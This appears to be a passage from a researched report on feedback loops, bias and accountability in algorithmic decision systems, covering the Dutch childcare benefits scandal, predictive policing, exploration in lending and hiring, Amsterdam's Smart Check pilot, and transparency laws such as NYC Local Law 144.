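Detection may instead get easier as the gap grows, since a large gap takes fewer decisions to detect. If *p* = *g*/40, which is again 25% at 10 points, the gap settles at about 9 points, whether it starts higher or lower. An employer with complete applicant records is probably closer to this case, and a lender that sees repayments only from the people it approved is closer to the case with a tipping point.

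### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A system used by the Dutch tax authorities, who wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, is among the best publicly documented examples of these links. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a House of Representatives committee, examined the conduct of ministers and senior officials, but the use of nationality in risk profiles was outside the committee's remit. The data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated that subject in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (July 2020). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) drew on both reports to assess the algorithm under human rights law.

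The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later. When parliament created the system in 2005, it left out a hardship clause that its legal advisers had recommended. In 2009 the tax authorities asked the government's lawyer whether they could reduce a family's benefit to zero if the parents had not paid their own share. He thought they could reduce it partially and should assess each case individually, and he called the strict option merely "arguable". The authorities chose the strict option. A family that owed €480 of a €12,000 childcare bill but paid only €400 could have to return its whole €11,520 benefit because it was €80 short. The authorities later applied the same rule to administrative errors such as a missing signature.

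In 2013 the authorities began using a risk-classification model. It learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, then used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and childcare, to give each new application a score from 0 to 1. Each month caseworkers received the 100 applications with the highest scores, while low-scoring ones were approved automatically.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The junior finance minister responsible for benefits told the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) in written answers that the immediate reasons for it were a fraud by a Bulgarian gang and errors by foreign students applying for housing benefit (*Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg*, 2021). The parliamentary committee describes the Bulgarian fraud as involving housing and healthcare benefits, so neither reason had much to do with childcare.

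The regulator concluded that using the indicator was discriminatory because it had no objective justification. The government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, since applicants got a higher score for being non-Dutch.

It is less clear whether the indicator was also statistically biased. The model predicted incorrect applications, whether deliberate or not, and people who struggled with Dutch forms may well have made more mistakes. The authorities said that as public information and the application form improved, the indicator stopped being useful, which fits this explanation. But the minister told parliament that nobody had recorded how much nationality contributed to detecting fraud.

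### What parents and officials could see

Caseworkers could see that the model had selected an application but not which indicators had raised its score. Parents did not know that an algorithm had selected them. If they asked which document was missing or what they had got wrong, they often received no answer.

European privacy law gave the parents little help, because it grants a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic only when the decision is fully automated. Amnesty International points out that parents with low scores had this right, since the system approved them automatically, but parents with high scores did not, because a caseworker had looked at their file.

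The people who were supposed to supervise the authorities also had trouble finding out what they were doing. In July 2017, in answer to the regulator's questions, the authorities denied using nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits department admitted that their answers had been incorrect or incomplete. The finance ministry's own data protection officer had also looked into a complaint about dual nationality, but accepted the benefits department's answers and told the complainant that nothing was wrong. The minister later said there was no sign that anyone had deliberately misled the regulator.

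### How objections and courts failed

Parents could object to a decision, but the authorities handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the official who had made the original decision. Parents who went to court usually lost. In December 2012 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, let the recovery of full benefits stand. Frans Weekers, then the junior minister, had wanted parents in one case to pay only their missing contributions. After the ruling, his officials advised him that the law now allowed only full recovery, and he gave way.

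The committee concluded that administrators and the courts "effectively reinforced each other" for years. The tax authorities chose a harsh reading of the law, asked judges to confirm it, and then cited the judgments as a reason not to change it, a loop that did not require an algorithm.

Responsibility was also split between two ministries. Finance ran the benefit, while Social Affairs set the rules, and neither proposed changing the law. Under a business case, the tax authorities received €25 million for extra checks on benefits and had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments. This arrangement lasted until 2019.

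The authorities also pursued parents in groups. In 2013 they set up a team, called CAF, to find people who organised fraud through childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the authorities could stop payments to all the parents who used it before investigating any of them. Officials assumed, without any figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong and 20% were innocent. In the CAF 11 case, they carried on even after concluding that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

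Parents whom officials considered guilty of "malice or gross negligence" lost the right to a repayment plan based on their income. They had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments or risk losing their car or home. They could also be refused debt counselling, and other organisations treated them as fraudsters. The CAF team's weekly reports showed that caseworkers thought parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith.

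### The damage and how it came to light

Between 2012 and 2019, Dutch authorities labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as having acted with malice or gross negligence. In a random check, 94% of the labels were unjustified by later standards, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded the reason or had not told the parents what it was. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and carers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Many families had fallen into debt, and some had lost their homes. Authorities also took hundreds of children from affected families, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

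The internal warnings had little effect. In March 2017 a technical coordinator in the benefits department wrote a memo recommending compensation for the CAF 11 parents. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the full memo until late 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, also recommended compensation in a report on 232 of the families. Ministers treated the case as isolated.

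Outsiders kept pursuing the case. DutchNews.nl's *Renske Leijten* (2020) describes the campaign by members of parliament Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt. Leijten later sat on the parliamentary committee. In 2019, questions from journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws prompted officials to re-examine CAF 11, and the officials found that its grounds had been too weak. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach that October. The regulator established what role nationality had played in July 2020, seven years after the model came into use.

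The Dutch government resigned in January 2021. The regulator later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for improper use of nationality data, Computable reported. Three years after the resignation, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

### Did the model learn from its own flags?

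Retraining could have created an amplification loop only if the model learned from applications it had selected itself. The authorities did retrain the model, and told the regulator that they kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications. But the regulator does not say in its description of the model where those examples came from.

Caseworkers' verdicts on flagged applications are an obvious source of training data, since low-scoring applications went through without a review. Random checks, or the later settlement of each family's benefit, could have supplied other data. The model therefore probably learned from cases it had flagged itself, but this has not been established.

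If it did, the strict rules could have made the problem worse. A caseworker who searched a file closely might find a missing signature, and the file would become another example of an incorrect application. The minister said in November 2020 that nobody had ever removed a case from the training data, so any such examples would still have been there a year after the Council of State rejected the all-or-nothing approach.

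The evidence does not suggest runaway growth, however. The extra weight the model gave to non-Dutch nationality fell over time. By the middle of 2018 it was so small that the authorities decided to remove the indicator, and it was gone by October. This does not prove that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed, because other indicators associated with nationality could have had the same effect. Yearly selection rates for the two groups would show whether it did, but nobody seems to have published them.

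### The six links in the Dutch case

| Link | Effect on the loop | Evidence from the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Bias to opacity | Feeds it | Inferred. Low-scoring applications escaped review, but the effect on later training data is unknown |
| Opacity to bias | Feeds it if verdicts become training data | Inferred. Caseworkers could not see the reasons for a score, but nobody measured how this affected their verdicts |
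| Opacity to weak accountability | Fails to stop it | Documented. Parents could not challenge a use of nationality they did not know about, and the regulator got a wrong answer |
| Weak accountability to opacity | Fails to stop it | Partly inferred. Important records were missing, but the reason is uncertain |
| Bias to weak accountability | Feeds it | Partly inferred. The fraud label cost parents help and credibility, but its connection to the model's bias is uncertain |
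| Weak accountability to bias | Mostly fails to stop it | Documented. Complaints in 2017 did not lead the authorities to remove the indicator |

The missing records had more than one cause. The authorities had not documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not confirm their statement that they had used nationality since 2013. One would expect such a gap from an organisation that did not think it would have to explain itself. But an employee who had searched the benefits database by nationality said he deleted all the searches because of privacy rules, which he may have misunderstood.

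The label of malice or gross negligence shows how an accusation can weaken the accused person's position, but most of the evidence about it concerns large debts and group investigations. An internal memo from 2016 proposed applying the label automatically to anyone who owed more than €3,000. Parents on low incomes tended to owe the most because they received the largest benefits. Amnesty International argues that this hit ethnic minorities especially hard, because they are overrepresented among people on low incomes. Inequality could plausibly have led to lost credibility in this way, without the risk model being involved.

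The Dutch evidence is strongest for the links between opacity and accountability. The authorities' wrong answer to the regulator went uncorrected for 21 months. During that time, the indicator disappeared because it no longer predicted errors, and no one had been held accountable for it.

### Was the algorithm to blame?

A sceptic could argue that harsh policy caused most of the harm and that the algorithm mattered little. The all-or-nothing approach began in 2009, four years before the model. Officials chose the childcare agencies for the CAF investigations and stopped payments to whole groups of parents. A second parliamentary inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked at Dutch fraud policy more widely. According to NL Times, it found that budget cuts and digitisation left people with less help filling out forms, while stricter fraud laws led agencies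 to punish innocent mistakes.

The model also seems to have selected too few applications to explain the scandal. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected at most about 7,000 between the start of 2013 and October 2018, far fewer than the number of people labelled malicious or grossly negligent. The actual number selected may be higher, because the authorities also said that caseworkers in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8. According to the minister, non-Dutch applicants had only a "slightly greater" chance of selection.

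Accounts differ on what happened next. Amnesty says payments were suspended immediately. The minister said that selection delayed a payment but, unlike in some CAF cases, did not stop the benefit before an investigation. The regulator's findings are closer to her account, since they mention delayed payments and requests for documents.

Officials also used nationality without using the model. After a tip concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The minister could not explain why, but said no further investigation followed.

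The sceptical reading is largely right about the total damage, and Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the model. But harsher penalties widen the gap that unequal selection creates between groups. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch applicants, and caseworkers check 1% of the first group and 1.2% of the second. Half of those checked have made a small mistake, so 50 Dutch and 60 non-Dutch applicants have to repay money. If each repays €10,000, the total is €1.1 million, and the non-Dutch group pays €100,000 more. With a proportionate repayment of €200, the total falls to €22,000 and the difference to €2,000.

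In this example, removing the bias in selection would reduce the total by only 9%, while a proportionate rule would reduce it by 98%. The harsh rule also makes the loss from the same small bias 50 times as large for the group it affects. A model that slightly favours one group may do little harm when a wrong flag leads to a letter asking for a receipt, but much more when it can lead to a family losing its home.

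Even if policy is to blame, opacity and weak accountability also contributed to the harm, because they helped the policy last for ten years. The authorities stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018, but that did not help families already in debt. Compulsory recovery in the other CAF cases continued until November 2019, when parliament insisted that it stop.

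## Correcting the loop in data and models

The Dutch tax authorities could remove nationality from their risk model by deleting one indicator. The bias in PredPol's model cannot be removed that way, because it comes from records that reflect where officers have patrolled. Correcting it requires changing which records the model is trained on, or collecting records that would never have resulted from following its predictions.

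### Dropping records from heavily patrolled districts

Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to represent the feedback between patrols and records, and also worked out a way to stop it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. The software sends the officer to district A on 900 days out of 1,000 and to district B on the other 100. The officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so A appears to have nine times as much crime.

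To repair the loop, the department filters the records before they reach the model, dropping each discovered incident with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. Here, the filter drops 90% of the 90 incidents from A and 10% of the 10 from B, which leaves nine from each.

In the urn, an officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws have different colours. If *x* is A's share of the balls and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the chances of adding a ball on a given day are

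A: x × λ_A × (1 − x)
B: (1 − x) × λ_B × x

Both contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new balls arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B regardless of what the urn already holds. With the filter, if the urn starts with too many balls for A, the new ones gradually pull A's share back to the correct value instead of reinforcing the error.

However, the filter discards a lot of data. It keeps only 18 of the 100 incidents when patrols are split 90 to 10, and would keep about two in 100 with a split of 99 to 1.

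Survey statisticians have long used inverse-probability weighting, which keeps every record. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson described the method in 1952. It counts each observation as 1 divided by the chance of collecting it. An incident in A counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11, and one in B as 1/0.1, or 10, so both districts end up with a total of 100. Ensign and colleagues describe their filter as a version of this method that drops records instead of weighting them. Weighting can make the estimates erratic, because one chance discovery in a district with 1% of the patrols would count as 100 incidents.

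In the Oakland simulations, the filter stopped the runaway feedback, and the first district's share of patrols converged on the correct values, 56.7% when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the randomly chosen district. When the team added residents' reports, it filtered only the incidents that patrols discovered, since reports do not depend on patrols.

A police department could use the filter without access to PredPol's code, because the filter changes only the input data. But the department would have to record whether an officer discovered each incident or a resident reported it. Every district would also need some chance of a patrol. The simulations chose a district at random each day, with better odds for the one with more predicted crime. PredPol marks the boxes with the highest forecasts, so a box that is never marked may have no discovered incidents to weight.

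The filter also corrects only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but officers search more people in A, so they discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 5% of visits to B. The filtered system would settle on sending two-thirds of the patrols to A.

Skewed reporting causes a similar problem. If residents of Oakland's first district reported only half of the incidents there, and the department gave reports and discoveries equal weight, the district would get about 44% of patrols instead of 56.7%, with or without the filter. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if reports and discoveries do not track true crime rates.

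### Deciding some cases at random

Weighting cannot help a lender that refuses everyone below a cut-off, because the lender has no repayment data from those people to weight. Exploration supplies the missing outcomes. In the urn model, the simplest form of exploration would be to send the officer to a random district every day. The records would then reflect the true crime rates, but the department would get no benefit from its forecasts. An organisation can limit this loss by randomising only a small share of its decisions.

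Suppose a lender turns down 10,000 applicants a year and decides to approve 200 of them at random. If 30% of the 200 default and each default loses $600, the defaults cost $36,000. In return, the lender gets an estimate of the default rate among everyone it refuses, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064

The true rate is therefore probably between 24% and 36%. If each repaid loan earns $150, the 140 good loans bring in $21,000, and the net cost falls to $15,000.

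With these figures, the lender breaks even when 20% of borrowers default, so it was right to refuse these applicants as a group. It may still be wrong about some of them, like the lender in an earlier example that underestimated recent immigrants. If 40 of the 200 are recent immigrants and six of them default, its estimate of their default rate is 15%, give or take 11 points, which is too imprecise to show that they are worth lending to.

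Lending to 200 recent immigrants would reduce the margin of error to about five points. (In practice, the lender might have to sample people with short credit histories instead, to avoid selecting by national origin.) If 15% default, the loans earn an average of $37.50 each, for a total profit of $7,500. If 30% default, the experiment loses $15,000. Exploration therefore costs least where the model has overestimated the risk of default, but the lender cannot know in advance where that is.

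### Interviewing the applicants a model knows least about

Random approval treats all refused applicants alike, although the model may already predict outcomes well for some of them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested a more selective approach on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters there rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

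The researchers compared two models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. The standard model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is greatest for applicants whose education, experience and other details are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 12% with an uncertainty of one point, and another has 10% with an uncertainty of four points. Their scores are about 14 and 18, so the exploring model selects the second for an interview. As the model is trained on results for similar applicants, the uncertainty and the bonus both shrink.

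Both models started with data from 2016 and 2017, then chose among people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The researchers updated them after every 100 applicants.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The standard model chose better candidates than the recruiters did but more than halved the Black and Hispanic share, while the exploring model improved on the recruiters in both respects. Its hiring rate was five points below the standard model's, perhaps because learning lowers the rate in the short term. A version without access to race, ethnicity or gender also chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. In the 2020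 working paper, the team reports that exploring models also learned more effectively in simulations where applicants' potential changed over time.

The researchers tested both models on old applications, so neither model chose anyone for a real interview, and outcomes were known only for applicants who had been interviewed. They estimated the hiring rates of 32% and 27% by inverse-probability weighting, which uses the outcomes of interviewed applicants to estimate those of similar applicants who were not interviewed. This seems reasonable because recruiters never met the applicants and knew little about them beyond what was in the data. A separate check, which relied on the random assignment of applicants to strict or lenient recruiters, also favoured the exploring model.

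The replay is less convincing as a test of feedback. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre majors for interviews but the recruiters had interviewed only five, it could learn only from those five. The study also counts a candidate as good if the company hired them. If interviewers are prejudiced against a group, an exploring model will learn that the company rarely hires people from that group and eventually stop selecting them.

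Some evidence that exploration can have lasting effects comes from the period before hiring algorithms. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation. They interpret this as a benefit of pushing employers to explore. However, they found no reports of companies using hiring algorithms that explore.

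### Who bears the cost of an experiment

Random approvals are easier to justify than most experiments because they give people loans they applied for. But 60 of the 200 borrowers in the example default. Under the score changes that Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed, random approvals would slightly improve participants' credit records on average but seriously harm the records of those 60.

A lender could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans or by not reporting these defaults to credit bureaus. Small loans are easier to repay, though, so the results might overstate how many people would repay larger ones. The lender could also limit the experiment to people just below the cut-off, but it would then learn nothing about people whom the model has badly underestimated.

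Sending officers to random streets exposes people who did not ask for a patrol to a greater risk of arrest for minor offences. Police who follow a forecast to the same district every day already impose this risk, on fewer people and perhaps because of a biased record. Random patrols therefore seem defensible, whereas stopping and searching random people would be much harder to justify. Police can also learn about crime from surveys of victims, as researchers did in Bogotá. Lenders have no equivalent, because refused applicants cannot reliably say whether they would have repaid.

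An uncertainty bonus, which favors people the model has little data on, would be a bad way to explore in policing or fraud detection. In hiring, it gives interviews to people with unusual records, but in a fraud model it would send investigators to them, and many of them would probably be from minorities. A plain random sample would spread that burden more fairly.

### Planning for fairness over many rounds

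Valdrighi and colleagues built exploration into an algorithm, called SELLF, that tries to keep decisions fair over many rounds when the outcomes of refusals are missing. It tries to limit both the measured gap between groups and the distortion that wrong guesses about refused applicants could add to it. For two of the three fairness measures in the paper, if neither exceeds 2.5 percentage points, the true gap cannot exceed five. (The third, equality of opportunity, needs stricter limits.)

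To estimate how wrong the guesses are, SELLF gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This works only if the lender has sometimes approved such people, which is more likely if it has used several versions of its model. If ten versions each had a 5% chance of approving a certain kind of applicant, the chance that at least one would approve such an applicant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. SELLF also adds a penalty when approved and refused applicants become too different, which encourages it to approve some people it is unsure about.

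The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data: American credit scores, the COMPAS records of defendants, and results from Brazil's national high school exam. In the lending simulation, the gap in approval rates between creditworthy members of the two groups averaged three percentage points. Four other algorithms, which saw outcomes only for approved applicants, had gaps of 30 to 41 points. But this fairness cost the simulated lender roughly 60% of its gains. It started with 1,000 units of money and averaged 1,246 over the run, compared with about 1,625 under the other algorithms.

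The other simulations gave less impressive results. In the bail simulation, the gap in accuracy between Black and white defendants was five points with SELLF and nine with an algorithm that ignored fairness. In the school simulation, no algorithm got the gap in students' chances of passing below the five-point target. The gap was 12 points with SELLF and 15 with the algorithm that ignored fairness.

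SELLF assumes that people keep responding to decisions in the same way, and that anyone it might refuse had some chance of approval in the past. A version that broke the second assumption by refusing everyone with less than a 25% chance of approval still kept the lending gap to five points. The simulations also assume that a decision does not affect the outcome it is based on, so they leave out self-fulfilling predictions.

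A bigger obstacle is that SELLF learns by trial and error over 500,000 simulated steps, and no lender could make that many experimental decisions about real people. Valdrighi and colleagues say that learning from live decisions may not be feasible when the stakes are high, and they leave a version that learns from historical records to future work.

### Simulating a system before deployment

Developers who cannot experiment on real people can use a simulation instead. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents software for doing this at the design stage. Developers specify the design choices, such as the type of model, and the facts they are unsure about, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The software then simulates many combinations of these over time and ranks the choices and unknowns by how much they affect a chosen measure of unfairness.

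The researchers tried it on three systems. In lending, the rule for setting cut-offs accounted for 77% of the variation in how much unfairness grew. Maximising profit led to more equal approval rates in the long run than enforcing equality of opportunity did. This is another case of a fairness rule backfiring. In software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse, the average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.3% to 2.9%, and the choice between two types of model accounted for almost all of the variation.

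In the policing simulation, which used artificial crimes, unfairness between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% on average. The share of crime that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots accounted for 69% of the variation, while the share they discovered inside accounted for only 5%. This supports keeping some patrols away from the hotspots.

Simulation can be quick. FairSense took 2.3 hours to test all 768 combinations for lending, and six minutes to test 33 well-chosen ones, which gave a similar ranking. The policing simulation, however, took nearly five days.

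She and her colleagues did not check the results against real systems, and they call the experiments this would require "extremely challenging (and ethically questionable)". They note that their findings agree with earlier analyses, including the urn model. This agreement is weak support, because the earlier studies made similar assumptions and, in lending, used the same credit scores.

The ranking is probably more useful than the forecasts, because a developer can use it to decide what to measure. Before buying any software, a police department could measure how much crime it discovers outside hotspots. But FairSense can vary only what the developer thinks to include, and a system may go wrong for a reason nobody thought of.

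### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a correction on real people with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, which the city began designing in 2019. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid the discrimination of earlier Dutch systems. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and test results, which the city agreed to share. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the people involved.

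The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that they were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

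To correct the model, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. These weights weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the old cases, whatever had caused it, unlike inverse-probability weights, which correct for how the data was collected.

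The correction worked in the test data, where the model now wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong widened, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

The city then used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in a pilot lasting about three months in 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers would have, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

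The excess of flags probably came from a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of applicants, roughly the rate in the city's earlier figures, a gap of 22% between women and men would arise by chance about one time in ten. The project's manager wanted another 12 months, and a longer pilot could have settled the question. But it would have subjected more people to investigations triggered by a model that might be discriminating against them.

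In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot. He later told the council that he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a biased algorithm. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants Deloitte. A council representing welfare recipients had called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use, but as of September 2025 it still described the model as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

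Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because the city went back to its caseworkers. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a predictive system with what the organisation would do without it. By that standard, Amsterdam had good reason to drop a model that was no more accurate than its staff, but it should also have addressed the staff's bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times, according to Pulitzer Center.

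The Smart Check pilot tested whether a correction that worked on old applications would also work on new ones, and the correction did not. The pilot did not test a feedback loop, since it was short and there is no sign that the city retrained the model on its results. The wider process did work as a correcting loop, because the city measured errors by group and an official who had to answer to the council acted on them within months.

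### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data it needs | Main cost | Where researchers or officials tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident filter | The source of each record and each district's chance of a patrol | Discarded records | Simulated patrols based on Oakland data |
| Exploration | Outcomes for people the model would normally reject | Defaults or unsuccessful interviews | Past applications to one company |
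| SELLF | Some past approvals of every kind of applicant | Lower profits | Three simulations |
| FairSense | Assumptions about how people and records respond to decisions | Computing and staff time | Three simulations |
| Reweighting by group | Past cases with each person's group | Larger gaps on other measures and for other groups | A live pilot in Amsterdam |

No one has yet shown that any of these methods works over several retraining cycles in the field. Reweighting is the only one in the table that was used in live decisions, and its benefits disappeared within the first few months. The simulations cover many more rounds, but they all rely on the researchers' assumptions about how people would respond.

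Following a real system for that long is possible. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits a public employment system using five years of actual decisions, although it notes that evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave is still limited. A lender that retrains its model every year could run a similar study of exploration. In some regions but not others, it would randomly approve a few applicants it would otherwise refuse, then compare the regions' models after three or four retrainings. Even if it stopped the study after a year, the lender would know more about the people it turns away.

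## Correcting the loop through disclosure, audits and law

No law requires a lender to run that kind of experiment. Most laws on automated decisions are meant to reduce opacity, by making organisations explain decisions or publish audits, or to strengthen accountability, by giving people and officials ways to object. They don't require changes to the data or the model. A few laws ban particular systems. Hardly anyone has measured whether bias fell after these laws took effect.

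### Reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell a refused applicant the main reasons, usually within 30 days. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. Federal regulators enforce these duties, and applicants can sue.

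Disputes correct errors in individual credit files. In a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports. One in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute, and about one in 20 saw a score move by more than 25 points. But disputes don't help someone whose file is accurate and nearly empty.

The notices are much less useful against bias between groups. The lender in an earlier example, which underestimated how often recent immigrants repay, could truthfully tell each of them that their credit history was too short. The notice would make the lender less opaque to the applicant but leave the bias hidden.

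### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right to an explanation only for fully automated decisions, so it did not help the Dutch parents whose files caseworkers had reviewed. Credit bureaus could argue that the right did not cover them either, because they produce the score but a bank makes the decision.

After a lender refused an applicant in Germany, the applicant asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The ruling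 directly addresses the problem of many hands, in which responsibility is divided among several parties and none can easily be held accountable.

In February 2025, the court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company doing the scoring must explain how it used the customer's data in terms the customer can understand. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but sending a complicated formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure in Wisconsin, where even the judges never saw how COMPAS worked.

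Such an explanation can still leave out the bias. Suppose an applicant needs 600 points and has 580, after losing 25 for a late bill and 30 for living in a postcode where most residents belong to a minority. Removing either deduction would have got her approved. If the company mentions only the late bill, its explanation is true, but she never learns about the postcode. A national court might demand more, but neither ruling entitles her to see each group's approval or error rates.

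Data protection authorities and national courts enforce these rights. SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score with 12 published criteria, though nobody seems to have shown that it is fairer. The announcement suggests legal pressure can change what a credit bureau does.

### Registers of government algorithms

People have to know that a system exists before they can ask how it works. Several governments therefore publish registers of the algorithms their agencies use, but many are far from complete. Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, and by January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only 5% of 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations were in the national register, though some of the 433 were still experimental.

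New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, a practice that New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised in a 2026 audit. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports the city's reply that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. Only an independent count of the tools in use can show whether the list is becoming more complete, because the list can grow while its coverage falls. For example, if the list grew from 40 tools to 60 while the number in use grew from 80 to 200, its coverage would fall from 50% to 30%.

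An agency that leaves a system out of an algorithm register usually faces no penalty. Entries can also be misleading. Amsterdam's register still described Smart Check as fairer than staff long after the pilot had failed. There is no good evidence that registers have reduced bias, though journalists and researchers can use them to decide what to investigate.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city to get an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* explains. The audit compares groups' selection rates using the same ratio that regulators use to look for disparate impact. It covers race and gender but not age or disability, so it would not have tested two of Derek Mobley's main claims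 against Workday.

The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to fix anything. It addresses opacity, and any consequences for the employer come from bad publicity and discrimination lawsuits.

Few employers have published audits. Ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could find results from only five companies. In a more systematic search, reported in *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

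These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most hiring tools, but the final version covered only those that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

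Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a software score, years of experience and a recruiter's rating. Because no criterion outweighs the others, the employer can conclude that it needs no audit. But if most applicants have similar experience and ratings, the score still decides who gets an interview. The recruiter may also have seen the score before giving a rating, and in the résumé experiment described earlier, people tended to follow such recommendations.

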